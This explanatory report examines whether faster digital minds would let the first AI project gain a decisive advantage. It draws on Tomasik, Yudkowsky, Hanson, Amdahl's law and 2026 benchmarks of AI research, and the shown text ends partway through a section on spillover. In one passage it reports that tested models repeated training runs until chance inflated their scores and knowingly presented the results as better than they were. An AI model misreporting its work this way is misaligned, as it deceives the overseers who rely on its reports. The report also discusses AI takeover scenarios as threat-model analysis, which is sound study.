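# Would faster digital minds give the first AI project a decisive advantage in a society that is already digital?

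## The question and the terms it needs

A *takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long that would take and who would control the result. In a *hard takeoff*, one AI system or project becomes far more capable than everyone else in a short time. In a *soft takeoff*, AI transforms society through many projects and sectors that advance together.

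One of the stronger arguments for expecting a hard takeoff is based on speed. A mind running on a computer might do in days the thinking that takes a person years. A project that owned such minds and set them to building better AI might leave everyone else behind before anyone could react. Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly on how to reduce suffering, answered this argument briefly in a very long essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014, revised until 2019). He argued that if enough of society already runs on computers when such minds arrive, other people will have the speed too, so the first project will gain no special advantage from it. This report asks whether his answer works.

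The *digital speedup* is how many times faster a mind or process on computers does a piece of work than human brains would. When the speedup is large, it is important to distinguish *calendar time*, which is ordinary clock time, from *subjective time*, which is measured by the amount of thinking done. At a thousandfold speedup, one calendar year contains a thousand subjective years, and one subjective year takes a little under nine hours of calendar time.

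Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known defender of hard takeoff, has used a much larger factor to illustrate the difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his example of minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and fit the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing into about 21 hours. Such minds might not need the year and a half that human engineers once took to double the density of transistors on a chip, because in his view that time reflected how much thinking people had put into the problem, not a law of nature. The essay adds that at such speeds, things other than thought would determine the pace of progress.

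The *first mover* is the project that first reaches the level of AI at which the speedup begins. The usual terms for what it might win come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. It might lead to a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able among other things to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. But someone could hold a decisive advantage and decline to use it. Tomasik recalls that the United States alone had nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. A singleton could also arise without a decisive advantage, if rival factions settled on a lasting agreement.

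### Speed is one claim, confinement another

"Hard takeoff" combines the claim that the change is fast with the claim that it stays inside one project. Most discussions don't separate them. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, a fast takeoff leaves a single actor, whoever has the first AI, in complete control of the process, while a slow one leaves the outcome to ordinary competition among governments and companies. The second claim is inferred from the first, because if the whole change takes a week, nobody else has time to copy it. This inference assumes that everybody else is still working at the speed of human brains.

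Either claim can be true without the other, as the table shows. Two of its examples are the positions that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson took in a 2008 debate.

| | One project | Many projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast by the calendar | Yudkowsky in 2008: human-like AI becomes superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, and its makers alone have it | The digital society in Tomasik's argument: research everywhere runs on fast minds, and no project has the speed to itself |
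| Slow by the calendar | A government takes over AI research, keeps the results secret and builds up its lead in small steps | Hanson in 2008: many people invent and improve many technologies over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution |

Hard takeoff occupies only the top left cell. Soft takeoff, as defined above, covers the whole right-hand column, because the definition specifies who advances but not how fast. This differs a little from common usage, in which "soft" suggests "slow".

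The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took over Hanson's side of the debate, predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People call this a "slow" takeoff, although it would be the fastest economic growth in history, since world output now takes about twenty-five years to double. Christiano is defending continuity, the idea that a weaker version of any powerful technology comes first. Even if he is right, a single project could still account for most of the growth.

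Tomasik accepts the claim about speed, at least for the sake of argument, but disputes the claim about confinement. If he is right, the case belongs in the top right cell of the table rather than the top left. He also suggests that sorting the possibilities by how long the process takes may not be the most useful approach.

### The argument, premise by premise

The passage comes at the end of a discussion of a different argument for hard takeoff, the argument from self-improvement, which Tomasik finds weaker. The simplest form of that argument uses two equations for *I*(*t*), the intelligence of AIs at time *t*. While humans build AIs with a constant level of skill, d*I*/d*t* = *c*, and intelligence grows linearly. Once AIs design their own successors, the growth rate is proportional to their current intelligence, so d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and intelligence grows exponentially.

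He gives several reasons for caution. It is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something equally intelligent, so AI's gains were, if anything, easier while humans were improving it. The problems may also get harder as the systems improve. Finally, an exponential with a small *k* can stay below a steep straight line for a very long time.

The argument from speed still holds despite all of this. Suppose digital researchers think a thousand times as fast as human ones but, because the problems have become so hard, make only a tenth as much progress per subjective year as human researchers now make per calendar year. They would still advance a hundred times as fast in calendar time. Tomasik therefore calls the difference in clock speed a stronger case for an intelligence explosion and answers it separately. His answer has the following premises.

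- P1: Digital minds run much faster than brains.
- P2: So AI development looks very fast by the calendar once AIs do it, even if it is slow in subjective years.
- P3: Speed lets one project take over only if others lack it.
- P4: By then enough of society is digital, through human-inspired subroutines and perhaps digital humans, for others to have the speed too.
- Conclusion: The speedup gives no unique advantage to a single AI project, and hard takeoff is not guaranteed.

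Defenders of hard takeoff claim P1 and P2, and Tomasik grants both. He never states P3, but he needs it to infer "no guaranteed takeover" from "no unique advantage".

P3 is ambiguous because "lack" can mean several things. Suppose a rival obtains the same speedup one calendar year after the first mover. The rival eventually has the speed, but if the factor is a thousand, the first mover lived through a thousand subjective years during that year while the rival lived through one. Or suppose a rival has equally fast minds but a hundredth of the computers to run them on. If sharing the speed means having it at some point and in some quantity, P3 is doubtful, because a project might take over while others technically had what it had. If it means having about as much speed at about the same time, P3 is far more plausible, but P4 then requires a society that is digital to that stricter standard.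 The argument holds only if "having the speed" means the same thing in both premises.

P4 introduces two new terms. Tomasik does not define *human-inspired subroutines*, but the term most naturally means software that does a piece of work modelled on what human minds do, without being a whole person. A *digital human*, also called an emulation, em or upload, is a working computer model of a particular human brain that can do that person's work. Tomasik qualifies digital humans with a "maybe", so his argument does not depend on them. This helps the argument, because digital humans might themselves be the technology that lets one project pull ahead. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues were already arguing over that possibility in the 2008 debate.

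More importantly, Tomasik makes P4 conditional, writing "*if* enough of society is digital by that point". He gives no date and does not say how much would be enough. Elsewhere in the essay he does give a reason to expect something like it, which is that the intermediate steps towards general AI would be commercially useful and so should spread widely before the last step arrives. Human-level AI within fifty years would have surprised him, and his median estimate was about ninety. That would give society a long time to become digital, so anyone who expects a much shorter wait has less reason to think the condition will be met. If it is not met, P4 could still be true as a conditional, but it would not help answer the question.

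### How modest the conclusion is

"Not guaranteed" is weak enough that someone who puts the chance of a hard takeoff at 90 per cent can accept the conclusion without changing their mind. Strictly, P3 and P4 together would support a stronger conclusion, that speed alone will not let any one project take over. Tomasik does not go that far, and he seems right not to, because the argument depends heavily on the undefined term "enough".

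The conclusion is also narrow because it concerns only speed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Yudkowsky expects improvements in the quality of machine thought to matter more than improvements in its speed. On that view, all four premises could be true and one project could still pull far ahead of the rest because its minds were better as well as fast. Tomasik disagrees. In a later passage on brain emulation, he argues that the main advantage of general AI in the short run would be its speed, and that higher quality would take subjective time and effort to develop. If Yudkowsky is right about quality, the case for hard takeoff does not depend much on the speed argument that Tomasik answers.

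Tomasik thinks an AI takeover could happen even without a hard takeoff. He finds it more plausible that a human-level AI would copy itself across the internet and seize control of infrastructure than that one would rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. He also thinks a singleton is quite likely to emerge in the long run, one way or another, partly because a ruler whose servants are computers can reprogram them to want to obey.

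Tomasik adds that research might also accelerate because more minds are working on it, however fast each of them is. He guesses that ten to fifty times more funding would speed up AI research at least tenfold, and that within a few decades digital minds could outnumber living humans. They might not need to sleep, either. But he says rivals with enough money and technical skill could multiply their own research in the same way, provided they were not too far behind the leader.

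This companion claim assumes less than P4, since it requires only a few rich and skilled rivals within reach of the leader, not a digital society. Its conclusion is also weaker. If three or four projects all have fast minds in great numbers and nobody else does, no single project would necessarily dominate the others, but everyone outside them would be about as far behind as in a hard takeoff. "Not too far behind" is also vague in the same way as "enough", because how far is too far depends on how much of a disadvantage a given delay creates when the leader is running at a thousand times human speed.

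Søren Elverlin, the contact for the *AISafety.com Reading Group*, an online group that posts video summaries of the papers it discusses, made a video presentation in response to the essay. Tomasik links to it at the start of the essay's next section, where he answers six arguments for hard takeoff drawn from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and says he agrees with some of the video's points and disagrees with others. He presents the video as a reply to those six answers, so it would be wrong to count it as a rebuttal of P1 to P4.

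The two sections do overlap in the fifth of the six answers, which contains an important concession. Tomasik imagines a human-level AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. If output scales in proportion to speed, it is worth 10,000 engineers, which is fewer than the number of AI developers he expects the world to have by then. With enough hardware, though, the AI could copy itself until its total subjective time far exceeded that of all human experts. Hanson thinks faster minds would produce a one-time jump in economic output but not necessarily faster growth afterwards. Tomasik accepts that this may be true but says even a one-time boost could radically alter the balance of power between humans and machines. He hopes AIs slightly below human level could help people make up some of the difference in speed.

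So the argument applies to rivalry between projects. It gives biological humans very little reassurance, because their brains run at the same speed in every column of the table.

It matters to Tomasik whether one project or many have the speed because the answer determines whom it is worth trying to influence. If the few developers of a "seed AI", a program built to improve itself from modest beginnings, will control the outcome, then people who want the future to go well should concentrate on those developers, or on the executives and generals above them. If society as a whole will shape how AI is built and used, then institutions, social dynamics and people with no technical training matter a great deal. Tomasik leaned towards the second view. He thought it extremely unlikely that any one of the AI companies of his day, such as DeepMind, would bootstrap itself to world dominance. He called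 it "probably naive" to court them in the hope of shaping the AI that takes over the world, though he saw some value in influencing them as one would influence other powerful people.

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have argued that hard takeoff may deserve most of the attention even if it is less likely, because society would have the least warning and the fewest people working on the problem. Tomasik calls the point reasonable but replies that hard takeoff might be too improbable to justify that focus, and that a good model of the most likely future is useful for many other decisions. The argument from a digital society shows that faster minds would not guarantee the first project a decisive advantage. It does not establish how improbable hard takeoff is, and the disagreement with Cotton-Barratt and Ord depends on that probability.

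## How much faster digital minds can run and what the speed buys

Tomasik barely defends P1, the premise that digital minds run much faster than brains. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he mentions the difference in clock speed between biological and digital minds, then turns to its consequences. The difference is real and very large, but it is less clear how much of it would turn into faster thinking. P2 also requires that thinking be the slow part of AI development, since only then will development look fast by the calendar.

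### From clock speed to thinking speed

Human neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps that happen one after another. Neuroscientists call this the "hundred-step rule." The brain compensates by doing billions of things in parallel. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) contrasts this rule with the speed of computers. He estimates that a computer processor of 2013 performed about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day, or roughly a billion a second. That is about ten million times as many sequential steps per second as the brain can perform.

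But a single step on a chip does very little; it might multiply two numbers. By a crude count, a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, since it has 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each, all active a hundred times a second. A processor that performs a billion operations a second, one at a time, would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to simulate one second of that activity, even though its steps are ten million times faster than a neuron's. Matching the brain's speed would take ten million such processors working in parallel, and running a thousand times faster would take ten billion.

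Those totals are unreliable as estimates of how much computation a digital mind requires. Yudkowsky thinks such counts overstate how much of its power a brain can apply to a scientific problem, and an AI need not copy the brain's methods. Better algorithms might greatly reduce the computation needed. The clock rate sets only an upper limit on how fast a mind could run, and the hardware and algorithms determine how close it gets to that limit.

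The first very capable AI might even be slow, because it might already be using a large share of the world's computing power. Yudkowsky can't rule this out, but he replies that an AI with a lot of hardware and poor algorithms has more to gain from improving the algorithms, so it might not stay slow. P1 could therefore become true gradually, as a small initial speedup grows.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A machine that does only a few things very fast doesn't qualify. At 10,000 times human speed, a speed superintelligence would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The definition holds the quality of thought at the human level and varies only the speed,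 which is the case P1 and P2 are about.

### One fast mind or many copies

A project with spare computing power can run one mind faster or run more copies of it, and the two may cost about the same. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human brains in which the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, and more steeply only near the highest speeds. Proportional cost makes sense if a subjective year of a given mind takes a fixed amount of computation, because twelve machines that finish the year in a month use as many machine-hours as one machine that takes twelve months. On that assumption, a thousand emulations at human speed cost the same per hour as one emulation at a thousand times human speed, and they do the same amount of thinking. Hanson's economy uses both options. His talk on the book, *What if Cheap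 Emulations?* (2023), describes emulations that run much faster than humans, most of them copies of the most productive people.

A faster mind has an advantage when steps have to follow one another, because it can shorten the sequence in a way that extra workers can't. Yudkowsky calls this sequential dependence "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone else had discovered electricity.

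Tomasik goes wrong here in equating one mind at 10,000 times human speed with 10,000 engineers. This assumes that output scales linearly with the number of engineers, but elsewhere in the essay he says that large engineering projects show diminishing returns to extra workers and that some tasks may be impossible to divide. Suppose a project needs 10,000 years of engineering work, including a chain of a hundred steps that each take an engineer a year and depend on the step before. Ten thousand engineers would need at least a century, and most of them would have nothing useful to do for most of that time, while the fast mind would finish the whole project in a year.

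Equating one fast mind with ten thousand engineers can also overstate what the fast mind can do. The engineers have ten thousand pairs of hands and as many different educations, and they can watch ten thousand machines at once, while the fast mind has only one education unless it spends subjective time acquiring others. It also has to wait for physical processes. At 10,000 times human speed, a three-day wait for a test result would last about eighty subjective years.

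How much the chain matters in real research is open to dispute. Yudkowsky argues that science and engineering improve far more with an extra decade than with extra people. Intel, he points out, has not hired twice as many researchers and brought out new generations of chips twice as fast. He also recalls a chess game of 1999 in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people who voted on their moves. The team played much better than its best individual members could have, but it still lost. (Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during the game, which, as Yudkowsky concedes, weakens the example considerably.)

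The poor performance of large groups has two possible explanations. Research may be sequential by nature, in which case speed is worth much more than the number of researchers to an AI project too. Or people may be bad at working together, because they have to explain themselves in words and each of them needs decades of schooling. Yudkowsky leans towards the second explanation and notes that AIs could copy skills from one another. If he is right, 10,000 copies of an AI would be worth much more than 10,000 engineers, and running one copy faster would be less of an advantage. A rival with slower minds but plenty of hardware could then make up more of the difference by running more copies.

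### How fast models wrote in late 2026

Language models are the nearest thing to digital minds whose speed we can measure. They read and write in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by an independent tester, ranks that Anthropic model first of 74 for intelligence and lists its output speed as 103 tokens a second, or about 4,600 words a minute. Adults read about 240 words a minute and type 40 or 50, so the model writes about twenty times as fast as people read and a hundred times as fast as they type. An author who finishes a thousand words in an eight-hour day averages about two words a minute, so the model writes more than two thousand times as fast as that author.

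These ratios overstate the speedup because the model writes much more than its reader sees. It took 232 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, enough time at its measured speed to generate 24,000 tokens of reasoning. On the tester's whole set of tasks, it generated 275 million tokens, compared with a median of about 73 million for comparable models. It needed 44 minutes per task, and Artificial Analysis ranks it 72nd of 73 on that measure, so the most capable model was almost the slowest to finish. If one of those tasks would take a person a full working day, the model is about eleven times faster on it, far less than its hundredfold advantage over a typist.

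Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price per token (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). According to Vercel, which resells access to such models, the fast mode of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, is the same model with more computing power behind each request. The price of fast mode therefore comes close to a market price for running one mind faster.

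That price is higher than Hanson's rule of proportional cost would predict. At 103 tokens a second and the standard $40 per million tokens, an hour of continuous output costs about $15. An hour in fast mode costs about $74, five times as much for two and a half times the output. The same $74 would pay for five copies at standard speed, which would together produce twice as much as the fast one. Copies are therefore cheaper for work that divides neatly, and fast mode is useful mainly to people who are waiting for the next step.

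The premium has fallen quickly, though. Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Two versions later, Anthropic's documentation listed fast mode at a third of its Opus 4.6 price. Specialised chips can increase speed further. In June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI was planning to offer its model GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras at 750 tokens a second, with limited capacity at first. That rate is about 140 times human reading speed.

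P1 was therefore already true of producing text in 2026, when models wrote about a hundred times faster than people type. For finished work, the speedup looks closer to tenfold, and only on tasks the models can do. The thousandfold speedup usually assumed in the argument is still an extrapolation.

### Amdahl's law

Even a true thousandfold speedup in thinking would not make a project a thousand times faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the reason in 1967, when he was writing about machines with many processors. Let a job take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of that time which a new technique can speed up, by a factor of *s*. That share now takes *p*/*s*. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as it did before. The job as a whole takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and so

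overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time a job needs and becomes a thousand times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of the original time, so it runs about ten times faster. Making the thinking a million times faster adds almost nothing more, because the rest of the job still takes as long as before.

| Share of the time spent thinking (*p*) | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
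|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The law applies to P2. In the earlier calculation, a thousandfold speedup made research a hundred times as fast despite harder problems, but this assumed that research consists entirely of thinking. Suppose thinking is 90 per cent of it. If harder problems require ten times as much thought but no more experiments, research goes about nine times as fast as today. If they also require ten times as many experiments, it goes at about today's pace.

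Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made the same objection without the algebra. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his view that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes will soon become the bottleneck.

The value of *p* varies from field to field. Mathematics depends almost entirely on thought, but particle physicists have to wait for accelerators, and Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He argues that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the bottleneck, they would run it around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do.

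That argument shows only where the bottleneck is now. Once thinking is a thousand times faster, nearly all the delay will come from the equipment. Yudkowsky expects a sensible agent to respond by working on faster equipment, which nobody has had much reason to build while slow human brains limited progress. He also expects fast minds to learn far more from data they already have. He compares them to a whole civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, working out the quickest way to get better hands. But he accepts that building new instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program, and that this delay could prevent a very rapid takeoff. Amdahl's law treats *p* as fixed, so it is a poor guide to the long run but a better one to the first months or years, the period that matters to a project trying to exploit a head start.

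### AI research waits for experiments

AI research has slow steps too, even though all of it happens on computers. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, which takes chips and hours no matter how fast they think.

Digital researchers also run on the same chips that their experiments need. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. Amdahl's formula assumes that the slow part of the job gets no slower. But if the thinking takes half the experiments' chips, and the experiments then take twice as long, the tenfold gain in the 90 per cent case shrinks to fivefold.

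People also slow research down as long as the models fail at some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied greatly by type of work and was, for example, 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 35 per cent for launching them. When an agent fails, the task goes back to a person, who works at human speed. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. They would give up a larger share of staff than of computing power, presumably because they regard computing power as scarcer.

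The group Epoch AI has tried to cover all of AI research in a list of more than sixty tasks, rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Such a list could eventually yield an estimate of *p* if someone also works out how long each task takes.

If experiments are the bottleneck, a researcher gains most by choosing them well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and gave each contestant 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, to be used within 120 hours. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same in every run, did the programming, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem,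 and models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

The score was a "compute multiplier", so a model that needed 20 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 40 would score two. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's run. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every fourteen months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

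The multiplier measures judgement, which can reduce the chip time that experiments need, while faster thinking can't. Suppose a human researcher uses the full 120 hours, and the chip is busy for 40 of them. An infinitely fast thinker with the same judgement would still need those 40 hours, so it would finish only three times sooner. With a multiplier of 2.3, it would need about 17 hours of chip time and would finish seven times sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that their multiplier means less time on the same hardware, and that a larger cluster is no substitute because it allows more experiments per round but no more rounds of learning from the results. In this respect, enlarging the cluster is like adding copies of a mind rather than speeding one up.

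Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether a fast mind can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder between them. They kept an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time and cost 53 per cent more, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain at all. The extra thinking may have helped, but far less than P1's extra thinking speed would need to if experiments stayed slow.

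There are also reasons for caution about the headline figure. The problems were small and came with a clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. They also examined 540 of the models' official submissions for new ideas and found many sensible combinations and some modifications of known methods, but no component that was absent from the existing literature. The human entries contained no such component either, so the test may not have required one.

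*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the published method's improvement, or 35 per cent on a generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

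Both models then presented their results as better than they were. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Owen and Bye report that the models' recorded reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the figures. Newer models that had probably come across the human method in training did better but didn't fully reproduce its results. A person has to check everything, and this slow step takes longer as the output grows. A model that produced dubious findings a thousand times faster would mostly make more work for its supervisors.

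The two tests are compatible. They used different models, and the best performer in *TasteVal* was not in Epoch's main test. More importantly, *TasteVal* rewarded improving a known score efficiently, while Epoch's test required an invention. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds two case studies that agree with Epoch's findings. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. So in late 2026, P2 had good support for work with a quick and reliable measure of success, but much less for work that produces new methods. That could change quickly if progress continues at the pace *TasteVal* records.

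### Whether the gain lasts

Tomasik takes from Hanson the point that a speedup produces a one-time jump in output. For example, if all the workers in a factory start moving twice as fast, output doubles. The following year they work at that same speed, so output stays the same. To keep growing at a higher rate, the factory would need its workers to keep getting faster.

Hanson expects machine intelligence to speed up economic growth. Yudkowsky describes a 1998 paper in which Hanson has the world economy doubling within months once computers can do skilled human work. Growth in that model comes from turning capital into workers, because an economy that can manufacture workers can expand as fast as it builds computers. So copying digital minds can raise the growth rate even if running them faster, by itself, only raises the level of output.

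The factory comparison stops holding when the workers' job is to improve the factory. In Bostrom's account of takeoff, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once AI supplies most of the effort, faster AI means more effort per calendar year, so the system's intelligence grows faster. Yudkowsky adds that nothing in economic history tests this, because no discovery so far has let people speed up their own neurons.

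If intelligence grows in proportion to itself, as in one of the two equations from the argument about self-improvement, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, then running the researchers *s* times faster turns *k* into *sk*, and the growth rate is *s* times higher for as long as the equation holds. At a thousandfold speedup, a doubling that used to take ten years takes less than four days. In this case Hanson's argument, as Tomasik reports it, fails even if the minds get no faster after that.

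If digital minds do keep getting faster, the result is more extreme. Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen if computing speed doubled every eighteen months and computers were doing the research. Taken literally, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. He has since given up the idea and now doubts that hardware speed will be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, because chip factories take too long to build and the sequential speed of processors has barely risen since 2004. He expects better algorithms to matter more. *TasteVal* gives some idea of what feedback from better algorithms might look like. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the probability of a runaway driven by research judgement alone rose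 from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

Under the other equation, d*I*/d*t* = *c*, progress doesn't compound, and Hanson is nearly right. If intelligence is now growing by 2 per cent of its present level each year, a thousandfold speedup multiplies *c* by a thousand, and the first doubling takes eighteen days. But each later doubling takes twice as long as the last, and after about fifty years, when the level has risen a thousandfold, growth is back to 2 per cent a year. Over the long run this is a one-time jump, though anyone competing with the first project during those eighteen days would find it hard to tell from an explosion. If slow experiments limit the speedup in research to tenfold, the first doubling takes five years.

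## How a head start in time becomes a gap in capability

P3, the premise that speed lets one project take over only if others lack it, is about how far ahead a project can get while its rivals are still slow. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom first compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far apart rival projects usually are. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the runner-up is a year behind, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, a year's lead makes little difference, and several projects will go through it together. A takeoff of medium length could produce either outcome.

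To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop in the twentieth century.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
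| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

(The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb is evidently measured to the two-stage design that the Soviet Union tested in 1955, not to its weaker bomb of 1953.) The gaps average a little over two years, but none was close to that average. Three were four months or less, and three were three years or more. In many cases spies and published information helped the laggard, and knowing that the thing could be done also helped. The third country arrived at least five years after the first, so even where the two leaders were nearly level, everyone else was far behind them.

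All six technologies needed factories, test sites or launch pads. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics discovered its two central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. So a lead of several years is possible even when there is nothing physical to build, and those behind may not know it.

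Two projects can also go through the takeoff at the same time and still differ greatly in capability. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts one year and a project that enters it six months ahead of the next. The leader needs nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. By then, the follower is still three months short of the crossover.

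A short comment by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, part of the online reading group on the book, weakens this example. Before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's AI comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The follower would then get much the same help during those nine months, and the leader might no longer be six months ahead at the end of them.

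### The arithmetic of a lead

A simple model separates the size of the head start from how much research the leader does during it. A research-year is the progress a project makes in one calendar year at human speed, and the threshold is the level of AI at which the speedup begins. When the leader crosses the threshold, the follower still has *d* research-years to go. From then on, the leader completes *L* research-years per calendar year, while the follower completes *F* until it crosses too.

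The follower therefore reaches the threshold *d*/*F* calendar years after the leader. This is its *calendar lag*, the time it takes to reach the point where the leader is now. During that time the leader advances by *L* × *d*/*F* research-years, which is the *capability gap* when the follower gets the speedup.

Suppose that *d* is a quarter of a research-year and *L* is 30. (*L* is the speed of research as a whole, including the experiments. By Amdahl's law, a thousandfold speedup in thinking would produce an *L* of about 30 if thinking took up 97 per cent of the work.)

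| Follower's speed before the threshold (*F*) | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human speed) | 3 months | 7.5 research-years |
| 10 | 9 days | 0.75 research-years |
| 30 (the leader's speed) | 3 days | 0.25 research-years |

A lead of three months grows to seven and a half years of research in the top row and doesn't grow in the bottom row. The head start is multiplied by the ratio *L*/*F*, so the leader's speed makes no difference if the follower is equally fast. If both projects ran at a thousand times human speed, the follower would be about two hours behind by the clock and still a quarter of a research-year behind in capability.

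Tomasik's reply depends on this ratio. *F* is the speed available to a project that hasn't yet built the crucial AI, and P4 amounts to the claim that a digital society would make *F* large. Tomasik needs only that the leader's advantage stay about as small as it was before the speedup, even if followers never catch up. For that, a rival must already have most of the leader's speed when the leader gets it. A rival that acquires the same speed three months later belongs in the top row of the table.

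The top row may overstate the follower's disadvantage because it assumes a sharp threshold. If the follower's speed instead climbs steadily from 1 to 30 as it covers the last quarter of a research-year before the threshold, it crosses after eleven days, and the gap is 0.9 research-years instead of 7.5. Tomasik's argument is therefore considerably stronger if Christiano is right that weaker versions come first.

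The model also assumes that both projects run at the same speed once both have crossed. If the follower has fewer chips and does only 20 research-years of work per calendar year while the leader does 30, the gap widens by ten research-years annually. In nine months, it would widen by as much as the whole gap in the top row. A follower with more chips than the leader would steadily close the gap.

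### When some of the progress leaks

In practice, followers also benefit from *spillover*, the progress they gain from the leader through publication, sale, copying, staff moves or theft, which the discussion so far has left out. Tomasik himself says in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that catching up is easier than leading, because the competitor knows what to aim for and which designs to reverse-engineer.

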